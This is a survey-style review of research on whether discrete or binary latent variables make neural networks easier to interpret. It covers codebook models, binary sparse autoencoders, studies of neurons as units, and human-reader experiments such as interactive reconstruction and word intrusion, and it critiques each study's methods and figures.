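They measured disentanglement on four image datasets with known true factors, such as object shape, wall colour and camera height. Their main metric, modularity, measures how far each latent variable is informative about only one factor. For every pair of a factor s and a latent variable z, they compute the share of the uncertainty about s that z removes, I(s; z) / H(s). For each variable, they divide the largest share by the sum of its shares and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two factors, and a variable removes 90 per cent of the uncertainty about wall colour and 10 per cent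 of the uncertainty about shape. The largest share is 0.9 of the total, so the variable's modularity is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The final score is the average over the variables. Because the metric considers factors one at a time, it cannot properly score a variable like the XOR bit.

| Model | Kind of latent variable | Average modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Continuous | 0.40 |
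| β-VAE | Continuous | 0.59 |
| Ordinary codebook | Discrete | 0.58 |
| Ordinary codebook with strong weight decay | Discrete | 0.69 |
| List for each variable, no weight decay | Discrete | 0.63 |
| One list shared by all variables, with weight decay | Discrete | 0.68 |
| List for each variable, with weight decay | Discrete | 0.76 |

The β-VAE, a continuous model whose training favours independent latent variables, did as well as the ordinary codebook. On an older metric of the same property it did better, scoring 0.37 against 0.28. So a model could reach a moderate score without discreteness, and discreteness alone did not ensure a high one. Weight decay added 0.13 to the final model's score and 0.11 to the ordinary codebook's, a large part of the total improvement. It made less difference when Hsu and colleagues added the lists to a different type of image generator, where removing weight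 decay lowered modularity only from 0.63 to 0.61.

These experiments favour discrete variables because the true factors in all four collections take a limited set of values. Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have fitted their method to such benchmarks. Scores ranged from 0.95 on simple computer-drawn shapes to 0.61 on pictures of a real robot. Hsu and colleagues judged the variables readable by changing them one at a time and looking at the resulting pictures. They admit they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

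### Codes in a game-playing agent

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined IRIS, an agent that was not designed to be interpretable. IRIS learns a model of its game and practises inside it. An encoder turns each game image into codes from a codebook of 512, a transformer predicts the codes for the next image, and a decoder turns codes back into images. Eaton and colleagues trained IRIS on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 steps of play.

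The researchers tested whether each code stood for a particular thing, such as water. For every code in every picture, they hid the other codes and used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of a picture matter most. They cut out the regions highlighted in the resulting heatmap, and a separate image-recognition network turned each cut-out into a vector. If a code always responded to water, its cut-outs should have had similar vectors.

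For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more similar than random cut-outs. A handful of codes were fairly consistent, including ones for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the agent's inventory. Even these had exceptions, and some codes that scored well had several separate clusters of cut-outs. Eaton and colleagues also looked for meaningful combinations of codes but found very few.

The method has serious limits. Eaton and colleagues discarded the 90 per cent of heatmaps that were entirely blank, which left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 codes. If Grad-CAM failed most times a code was used, the remaining heatmaps may not represent what the code usually does. The image-recognition network had learned from ordinary photographs, so it may have been poor at distinguishing patches of blocky game graphics. That would make random cut-outs look alike and hide real differences between codes. A code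 for something spread over the whole picture, such as darkness, would also look inconsistent. Eaton and colleagues did not swap codes to see how the picture changed, so they had no second method to check the heatmaps against.

They nevertheless conclude that they have disproved the idea that a codebook alone is sufficient for interpretability. If the heatmaps are roughly right, one agent is enough to refute that universal claim, but it cannot show how often codebooks fail.

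Their explanation is plausible. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole picture from all its codes together, and every vector it converts into a code already contains information from the whole picture. Training therefore does not favor representing water with one code, as long as the decoder can place the water correctly using the full set.

Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, changed this feature, although they were trying to improve play. They used a close copy of the same game, with a screen of 9 × 9 squares. Their starting point, like IRIS, encoded the whole picture together. Encoding each square separately raised the agent's reward from 43.36 to 58.92 per cent of the maximum. They then replaced the learned codebook with actual squares from the game, stored as codes. The agent adds any square it meets that is too different from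 all the stored ones, and never alters a code afterwards. This raised the reward to 64.96 per cent.

These codes are easy to interpret because each one is a 7 × 7 pixel picture, often of a single kind of terrain or object. Here the more readable codes also produced the better player, without the loss of accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues found. But the method relies on the game being drawn on a regular grid from a small set of pictures. Dedieu and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the size of the squares and could need a very large codebook where appearances vary more. The codes also show only what is on the screen, not why the agent acts as it does.

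### Codebook studies of 2025 and 2026

Ordinary images have no such grid, and their meaning seems to lie in combinations of codes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, studied an image generator that builds each picture from a 16 × 16 arrangement of codes. The most common codes in pictures of dogs tend to be codes for the background, so they trained a second network to recognise the subject of a picture from its codes, and used that network to find the codes that mattered most. It picked the right one of 1,000 subjects 53 per cent of the time, so the codes together contain a good deal of information about the subject, though this doesn't show that any single code stands for "dog".

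The method can still provide useful information, such as evidence of bias, even if a reader can't name a single code. When Yang and colleagues asked a generator for pictures of a doctor, codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture on average, and codes associated with black doctors appeared 2.32 times.

Other recent work attaches codebooks to language models without changing the models, which avoids having to interpret a new network. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a codebook to convert the internal vectors of one layer into those of a later layer. The same word often received different codes in different contexts. In film reviews, "entertainment" received one code when the review was negative and another when it was positive. Of the words assigned to the first code, 91 per cent came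 from negative reviews, and 97 per cent of those assigned to the second came from positive reviews. Most codes were less clear-cut, and on tasks with two labels, an average of 60 to 76 per cent of a code's words came from texts with the same label, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random assignment.

Garg and colleagues also asked 14 people to guess, from word clouds made from the codes, whether the model had judged a review positive or negative. They guessed correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for word clouds from a clustering method. This is evidence that the codes are readable, but it comes from only 19 reviews. Clustering also sorts vectors into discrete groups, so the experiment shows that one discrete method was more readable than another.

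To test whether the codes were important to the model, Garg and colleagues removed a code's direction from the vector for a sentence and measured how well a small classifier could still label the sentence. Their method produced the largest drop in 5 of 12 settings, more often than any rival method. With one model, accuracy on film reviews fell to 6 per cent. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent, so removing the direction must have reversed most of the labels rather than just erasing information. With another model, on news topics, the drop was only 1.6 per cent. The codes are also an incomplete record of what passes between the layers, because the decoder also receives the original continuous vectors. In most settings, removing that access made the codes more alike and less important to the classifier.

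Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, applied a similar codebook to the last layer of several language models. In 6 of 9 reported cases, removing a code's direction changed the model's confidence more than removing a direction found by clustering, though the difference was often small (0.726 against 0.722 on one news task). The codebook's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources. With 500,000 vectors, it used about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.5 for a standard clustering method.

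Yu and colleagues also compared codes with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list. On film reviews, removing a code changed confidence by 0.296, and removing a sparse autoencoder feature changed it by 0.058. However, they kept only the strongest feature for each vector, although sparse autoencoders are meant to spread information over several. They present the result as a complementary comparison rather than a contest, which seems right.

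### What made codes meaningful

The clearest successes all involve data that already fall into distinct categories, which gives the codes something to correspond to. The artificial system has exactly 100 states, the benchmark pictures have factors with a few values each, and the game draws its map from a limited set of squares. By contrast, the codes for ordinary video in *Probing the Latent World* reflected differences of degree between actions, and only five of the eight available codes were used. Codes for months or for names beginning with B suggest that text lies in between, with some sharp categories but much that varies by degree.

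Sharp categories in the game were not enough to make IRIS's codes readable, so the way a network uses its codes must also matter. Eaton and colleagues attribute the problem to each vector drawing on the whole picture. That cannot be the full explanation, because attention heads in a language model also draw on all the earlier text, and Tamkin and colleagues still found readable codes there. The number of codes that share a job may matter more. With k = 1, each head or block in the artificial test passed on a single code, so it could not spread a state over several. An agent that describes a picture with dozens of codes can divide the information among them in many ways, and its training rewards only the quality of the result. Encoding each square separately removes that freedom, and scalar lists combined with weight decay reduce it. No one has varied these conditions one at a time in the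 same network, so this explanation remains a guess.

The studies also differ in how they chose which codes to judge. Eaton and colleagues scored all 477 codes that had usable heatmaps, and only a handful did well. Tamkin and colleagues searched for codes with clear meanings and reported examples. At their default codebook size, the large language model has 10,000 codes for each of 16 heads in 24 layers, or 3.84 million in total, many of which may never be active. Thousands of codes could be readable and still make up less than one per cent of that total. Tamkin and colleagues show convincingly that readable codes exist in language models and can control the output, but they do not report what share of the active codes a person could name. Their results may therefore differ less from the poor average in IRIS than they appear to.

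## Binary and graded features in language models

Networks with codebooks usually differ from continuous networks in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much the on/off values alone help people interpret the network. Sparse autoencoders allow a closer comparison. They represent a language model's internal state as a few active features, each with a strength, and researchers can compare them with a second version in which every feature is either on or off.

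### Strong and weak activations

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) explained that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for better units. It takes a vector h from inside the model, computes a strength zᵢ for each of thousands of features, keeps most strengths at zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

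ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b,

where wᵢ is the learned direction of feature i and b is a constant. The common versions differ in how they keep most strengths at zero. A ReLU autoencoder replaces negative strengths with zero and penalises the total of the rest, a gated one also removes strengths below a threshold, and a top-k one keeps only the k largest.

Many of these features are interpretable only when they activate strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one that responds to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, but to varied text unrelated to code in the bottom 30%. The paper also mentions a general concern that the exact strength of a feature could carry hidden information, much like leakage in a soft concept. Setting every strength to 0 or 1 would address both problems, though it would have the usual drawback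 of a threshold.

### The Binary Autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do this with a step function. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix to get a list of numbers x, by default four times as long as h. For Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model whose internal state has 2,048 numbers, that gives 8,192 features. Each number then becomes a bit:

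γ(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x < 0.

The decoder adds up the directions of the features that are on, plus a constant, so a feature contributes the same vector every time it is on.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = (average of |h − ĥ|) + αₑH + α_cD.

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the average distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one over a batch of 512 states. The other two are penalties on the batch as a whole. If pᵢ is the share of the batch for which feature i is on, the entropy penalty is

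H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that is on for half the batch adds 0.5 to H, while one that is on for 1 per cent adds only 0.07, so the penalty favours rare features. It also tolerates features that are almost always on, since one that is on for 99 per cent of the batch adds just 0.01. (The usual entropy of a binary variable has a second term for the chance of being off, which this formula omits.)

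D is the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of different features. If two features are each on for 10 per cent of the batch and always appear together, their covariance is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are independent, it is zero. D discourages the network from learning near-copies of the same feature.

The penalties use the whole batch because an ordinary sparse autoencoder enforces sparsity on each state separately. A feature can therefore be active in nearly every state even when each state has few active features. Cho and colleagues call such features dense and argue that they merge several meanings.

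The design also helps with the XOR problem, in which a model mixes two fair bits without changing its output. The entropy penalty pushes features away from being on half the time, and the decoder can only add up separate effects. Neither guarantees that the features match anything a person would name.

To train through the step function, Cho and colleagues use a surrogate gradient, replacing the zero derivative with

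σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is 0.25 when x is at the threshold and about 0.007 when x is 5. Training therefore mostly adjusts features that are close to switching.

As a first check, they built artificial vectors by adding up random subsets of r fixed directions, so the true entropy was r bits. The entropy computed from the trained features matched r when the penalties were on. Without the penalties it was clearly higher, so the features were using more bits than the data needed.

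### Counting interpretable features

A language model judged whether the features were interpretable, and no people took part. Cho and colleagues also changed the standard scoring method, in which a language model sees text marked with numerical strengths, writes an explanation, and then predicts the strengths on new text. They argue that language models handle numbers poorly. Their method collects the tokens for which a feature is among the ten most prominent, and shows five of them in context to a judge such as GPT-4.1. The judge writes a phrase, such as "body part nouns", and then answers yes or no to whether it fits each of up to eight other tokens. The score is the share of yes answers.

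Binary features don't vary in strength when they are on, so Cho and colleagues rank each one by how far its current value is from its average. A feature that is on for 1 per cent of inputs is 0.99 from its average when on and 0.01 when off, so it ranks high only when its value is unusual.

The table gives the number of features that GPT-4.1 rated as interpretable, with the average score over all active features in brackets. The last row is for the larger Llama 3.2-3B.

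| Layer | ReLU | Gated | Top-k | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 1,251 (0.29) | 6 (0.29) | 2,763 (0.45) | 2,449 (0.44) |
| 1B, layer 9 | 1,274 (0.25) | 80 (0.60) | 2,542 (0.46) | 3,624 (0.39) |
| 1B, layer 11 | 1,380 (0.26) | 1,026 (0.56) | 2,684 (0.45) | 4,140 (0.38) |
| 1B, layer 14 | 1,600 (0.22) | 2,250 (0.44) | 2,004 (0.42) | 3,971 (0.32) |
| 3B, layer 20 | 1,289 (0.31) | 3,580 (0.44) | 2,508 (0.43) | 6,805 (0.35) |

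The binary version found the largest number of interpretable features in four of the five cases, but it never had the best average score. A feature counted as interpretable if it scored above zero, which required only one yes out of eight. At layer 11, 76 per cent of the active binary features met this standard, compared with 79 per cent for top-k. The binary version found more interpretable features because many more of its features counted as active.

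Cho and colleagues reply that the binary version also captures complex features that are hard to put into words, which lower its average. If they keep only its best 3,500 features at layer 11, the average rises to 0.57. That comparison is unfair to the baselines, which keep their own bad features. But Cho and colleagues also plot the averages for equal numbers of each method's best features, and the binary version is ahead in most cases there too.

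More seriously, the counts depend on how one ranks the features. Cho and colleagues rescaled the feature strengths in the ReLU autoencoder, without retraining it, so that every feature had the same average and spread. The number of interpretable features rose from 1,600 to 2,661 at layer 14 and fell from 1,380 to 482 at layer 11. Since rescaling alone can change the count by a factor of almost three, some of the differences between methods probably come from the ranking too.

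The judge also scores some features too high and others too low. It receives only tokens for which the feature was prominent, so it doesn't penalize a vague phrase that would fit thousands of other tokens. One feature responded to word fragments ending in "em", as in "trembled" and "lemme". The judge interpreted it as being about trembling or shaking and gave it a score of zero, although a person could describe it in a few words.

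Scoring a network with random weights would be a useful control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for such networks. Cho and colleagues report no such control, so we don't know how many "interpretable" features their method would find in a random network.

### Binary values or the entropy penalty?

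Cho and colleagues changed two things at once, the values and the penalties. One of their own experiments partly separates them. In what they call more-bit decoding, they combine C neighbouring bits into one graded number before the decoder uses it:

h = (b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2^(C−1) b_(C−1)) / (2^C − 1).

Two bits give the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and four bits give sixteen levels. The penalties still apply to the bits, and the number of features that reach the decoder stays at 8,192. The purpose is to lose less information. These are the results at layer 11, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as judge:

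| Bits per feature | Reconstruction loss | Interpretable features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

Graded features were fewer than binary ones, but more accurate and, on average, slightly more readable. Cho and colleagues think that binary values split one continuous attribute into several features, and that the extra bits merge them again. If so, the binary version's count is large partly because it counts the same attribute several times. They also write that decoding with more bits still beats the sparse autoencoder baseline. This is true of the ReLU autoencoder, but the top-k autoencoder had 2,540 interpretable features under the same judge, more than the three-bit and four-bit versions.

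Quirke and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, with binary values and no entropy penalty. They mostly used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. Both versions kept the k strongest features, and the only difference was that one then set them all to 1. Their judge, Llama 3.1, had to distinguish 50 passages in which a feature was active from 50 random ones in which it wasn't, so a vague description would lower the score.

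In a model with 135 million parameters, the binary features were at least as readable as the continuous ones at every layer and every k, but they reproduced the model less accurately. The readability advantage disappeared, and often reversed, when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. This happened because binarisation had produced some extremely common features, including unreadable ones that were active for more than half of all tokens. No continuous feature was active for more than 10 per cent.

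Weighting features by how often they are on can greatly change the share that counts as readable. Suppose 99 readable features are each on for one token in a thousand, and one unreadable feature is on for half of all tokens. Then 99 per cent of the features are readable, but about 83 per cent of the activations come from the unreadable one. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information weak activations used to carry had moved into these common features. They cannot recommend binary versions for most purposes.

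In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, however, the binary features did better even after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests. But these scores are also generous. One binary feature scored perfectly as a detector of words about searching, yet it missed several of them in the passages the researchers looked at.

Cho and colleagues' entropy penalty targets the kind of common feature that spoiled Quirke and colleagues' results, and few such features appear in their trained autoencoder. A reasonable guess is that binary values make a typical feature easier to read, while the penalty stops the leftover information from collecting in a few features that are always on. Cho and colleagues did not test this, because they never scored a binary autoencoder with the penalties off or a continuous one with a comparable penalty on common features. The two groups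 also used different models and judges.

### Features that lie on curves

Some quantities may not suit on/off features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months, in order around circles. A point on a circle needs two continuous coordinates, and neither means much alone. This arrangement is useful for arithmetic because adding two days can be done by rotating two sevenths of a full turn. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for sums of this kind. They also report that position on the circle varies continuously with time, so an early hour on Tuesday is slightly closer to Monday.

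Later work has made models' representations of the days of the week look less continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the seven days and moved a model's internal state around it in equal steps. When they did this at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they moved the state at a late layer.

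They also tested whether positions between days on the ring represent anything. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant words such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring, derived from late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. This suggests that the model represents the time of day mostly outside the ring.

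Uncertainty between days didn't move the state into the gaps between them either. With a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Here the day is discrete and the confidence is graded, so an on/off feature for Monday would record the day but lose the confidence.

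Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays, which are already seven discrete values. Counting is a better candidate for a graded feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It represents the running count as a position along a curve in its internal space, and attention heads then twist that curve as part of computing the prediction.

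A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into features, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular spot. One feature might respond most at around 40 characters and less at 35 or 45, while its neighbour responds more strongly at 50. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, also found features with such hill-shaped responses, and reports that their automatic labels often did not reflect their role in counting.

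A person could give each feature a name, such as "about 40 characters", and still not notice that the features are parts of one counter. If the features were binary, each would switch on for a range of counts and off outside it, instead of rising and falling gradually. The model could still recover a rough count from which features were on, but a reader would see separate switches instead of a single quantity. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features, since some concepts suit one and some the other.

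### Ordinary neurons

The case for any of these methods assumes that a model's own neurons are hard to read, which researchers have recently begun to dispute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in MLP blocks describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons have an understandable job. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

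These units are continuous, so if the estimate is even roughly right, a variable doesn't need to be discrete for people to understand it. But the figure depends a good deal on what counts as one job and on how weak a response one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one idea, while a stricter reader could count several. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the number as precise.

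A more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea with interventions. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the better a short description captured it. Given such a description, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, although the alternative was random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

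Their result supports ignoring weak activations, which is half of what a binary feature does. It doesn't support the other half, ignoring differences in strength among the remaining activations, because they kept those strengths. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's internal state, so the direction is always the same and the amount is graded.

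In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier researchers were wrong to focus on what activates a neuron, because what it adds to the output is often clearer. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description of what activates the neuron never mentions John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

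That still allows a neuron to add different things on different occasions, and it doesn't mean that one neuron explains an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally relate to that fact. The number of neurons that matter also seems to grow with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same limit of 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, a larger model therefore has more neurons to read for each token.

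## Experiments in which people read latent variables

In most of the studies so far, a researcher or a language model judged whether a variable was readable. Fewer experiments have used outside readers. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant, because some of its models had a discrete variable and others did not. It gave people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the variables, rather than relying on their opinions of them.

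### Matching an image

A generative model g turns latent values z into an image g(z). In interactive reconstruction, the computer picks two sets of values, z and z′, and shows both images. The person controls z, with a slider for each continuous variable and a row of buttons for each discrete one, and the first image changes as they do so. The goal is to make it match the target, g(z′), closely enough. For handwritten digits, the measure is

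agreement = (pixels with ink in both images) / (pixels with ink in either image),

and the person succeeds at 75 per cent. If the two digits together cover 100 pixels, they must share at least 75. After 45 seconds of unsuccessful effort, the person may skip the question.

The controls have no names, so people have to find out what each one does. Someone who has worked out that the second slider rotates the digit can go straight to it instead of trying every control.

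Ross and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial datasets whose true variables they knew. One, Sinelines, contains curves that are the sum of a straight line and a wave. Its five variables are all continuous: the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. People completed 83 per cent of the questions when the controls were the true variables, and 34 per cent when they were the variables of a plain autoencoder, a network trained only to compress the curves and rebuild them. For the other dataset, pictures of simple shapes, the figures were 75 and 15 per cent. People can therefore use continuous variables very well when each one controls something they recognise.

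Handwritten digits have no known set of true variables, so for them Ross and colleagues compared five trained models. The first two were a plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder. The third was a β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder trained to make its variables statistically independent. The fourth added a ten-valued digit variable to the β-TCVAE and took its values from the correct labels during training. The fifth, InfoGAN, also has a discrete variable but learns it without labels. Fifteen people recruited online tried each model, and each person answered seven questions.

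| Model | Discrete variable | Share completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE with digit variable | Yes, from labels | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| β-TCVAE | No | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| InfoGAN | Yes, without labels | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| Variational autoencoder | No | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | No | 0.38 | 5.6 |

The results suggest that people benefit from a variable that matches a category they already know, rather than from discreteness as such. The best model has a discrete variable, which is consistent with the claim in the DisARM paper, but so does InfoGAN, and people did worse with InfoGAN than with the entirely continuous β-TCVAE. This is probably because labels made the ten values of the best model's variable correspond to the ten digits, while InfoGAN formed its ten groups without labels and separates the digits imperfectly.

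Students' remarks in a smaller study support the same conclusion. Ten students tried three of the models while thinking aloud, and nine of them found the one with the labelled digit variable the easiest to understand. One student explained that it "let you choose the number", and all the others commented on this in some way. When they could type in names for the controls, they called the buttons "number", "digit" or "class". They gave some of the β-TCVAE's sliders names such as "4-5-3" and "6-7", because moving them turned one digit into another. The students liked being able to choose the digit separately from everything else. Buttons that each changed both the digit and its slant would be just as discrete, but would not have let them do this.

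Still, discreteness may have helped. Digits have no natural order for this purpose, so a single slider would have to put all ten in a line and pass through blends of neighbouring digits.

### Why the digit experiment cannot settle the matter

The closest comparison is between the two β-TCVAEs, but one had an extra control on top of the same five sliders, a digit variable that was discrete and came from labels. No model had a continuous digit variable trained with labels. InfoGAN differs further because it is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. Each model also produced its own target images, so people did not all face the same questions.

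The samples were also small, with 15 people per model. Completion varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 for each of the β-TCVAEs. The difference of 0.11 between them therefore has a standard error of about 0.09 and could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the difference between InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE. The difference between the labelled model and the plain autoencoder is much less likely to be due to chance. People using the labelled model completed almost twice as many questions, and their images were much closer to the target during each attempt.

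Ross and colleagues also excluded anyone who solved none of the seven digit questions, partly because several people never realised they could use the buttons, which had not appeared in the practice questions. This probably made the discrete models look better, since it removed some of the people who had failed to use the discrete variable. But it also made the worst models look better. Only 42 per cent of participants met the requirement for a ten-variable version of the plain autoencoder, compared with 88 per cent for the labelled model with ten sliders.

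Some people also succeeded without understanding anything. With the plain autoencoder, they often moved one slider at a time and watched whether the agreement score rose. One student said this took so little attention that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it. Much of the plain autoencoder's 0.38 may come from such trial and error. Ross and colleagues considered whether it could also explain the differences between models, since people have less to search through when a model can draw fewer kinds of image. But people did better with the labelled model than with the ordinary β-TCVAE, even though the labelled model could reproduce a wider range of images.

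### Sorting a variable into low, medium and high

Ross and colleagues compared their method with a simpler task, in which a person sees one image or curve and decides whether a hidden variable is low, medium or high. In one version, groups of examples show what each level looks like. The variables are continuous, but the display and the answers divide them into three categories.

On its own, this task would have wrongly ranked the plain autoencoder's tangled variables as more readable than the true variables of Sinelines (slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase). People answered correctly 81 per cent of the time for the autoencoder and 65 per cent for the true variables, compared with a third expected from guessing. They also rated the autoencoder as easier.

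One reason was that the autoencoder's "high" and "low" examples sometimes varied so little that people could pick the group that looked most like the curve without knowing what the variable meant. One participant described this as "blind trust" in visual matching. The other reason was that some of the true variables fit poorly into three categories. Phase is circular, so a wave with a phase just above zero looks almost the same as one with a phase just below a full turn, yet the first counts as low and the second as high. Frequency is also impossible to see when the wave is nearly flat.

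People's own reports did not reveal the problem. Their average agreement with the statement "The dial makes sense" was 3.73 out of 5 for both models, and they were about equally confident in their answers for each. In the think-aloud study with interactive reconstruction, by contrast, students rated their understanding of the five-slider labelled model at 3.6 and their understanding of the plain autoencoder at 1.4.

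A display with a few tidy categories can therefore make a variable seem more readable than it is. But Ross and colleagues did not show that the categories alone caused this, because the task also removed the sliders and presented one variable at a time. In another version, people saw rows of gradually changing curves instead of three groups and still rated the autoencoder as easier, but they still had to answer low, medium or high.

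### Finding the word that does not belong

Topic models provide an older test of discrete latent variables. They treat each word in a document as coming from one of K topics. Each word's topic is a discrete latent variable, while a document's topic proportions are continuous. Each topic gives every word a probability, and people usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a way to test whether a topic's most probable words make sense together. In word intrusion, a person sees the topic's five most probable words mixed with a sixth that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and tries to pick out the sixth. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the topic has no clear theme, they can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. In a second task, topic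 intrusion, a person sees the title and opening of a document with four topics and picks the topic that does not belong to the document.

The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight people answered each question. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best but did worst with human readers. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with less readable topics. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight readers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the model's own words for that topic.

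All three models use the same kind of discrete variable, so discreteness cannot explain why some were easier to read. The results also show why a good statistical fit, which the DisARM paper measured, is weak evidence of readability.

Chang and colleagues note that the correlated topic model's low score may partly be an artefact of the test. That model lets topics occur together, so the intruding word might come from a closely related topic and seem to belong. This would make their comparison between models less certain, but it would not explain the problem with topics such as the one containing "taxis".

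Researchers soon used word intrusion on other representations. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), three judges looked for intruders in word lists taken from dense word vectors and from sparse ones, in which most of the numbers are zero. Agreement between the judges rose from 57 to 71 per cent with the sparse vectors. *SPINE* (2017) moved such tests to a crowdsourcing site and sampled 300 of its 1,000 dimensions. These experiments tested sparse vectors, whose nonzero numbers can still take a range of values. The results suggest that people may like on/off variables partly because few of them are on.

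### Intruders among features and images

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to the features of sparse autoencoders. The reader sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that does not. People found it 65 per cent of the time across 56 features, against 20 per cent for guessing. With passages from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, they found it 78 per cent of the time. The readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so outsiders might do worse.

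Paulo and Belrose also tested whether the strength of a feature's activation carries meaning. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If features were either on or off, with one meaning each, a reader should do no better than chance at finding that passage. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating passage among four strongly activating ones 51 per cent of the time, but could not find a strong passage among weak ones. They conclude that most of these features cannot be both binary and limited to one meaning. A simple scale from weak to strong does not seem to explain the one-sided result either. Weakly activating passages may often have less in common with each other, which would fit the earlier evidence that features are clearer when they activate strongly.

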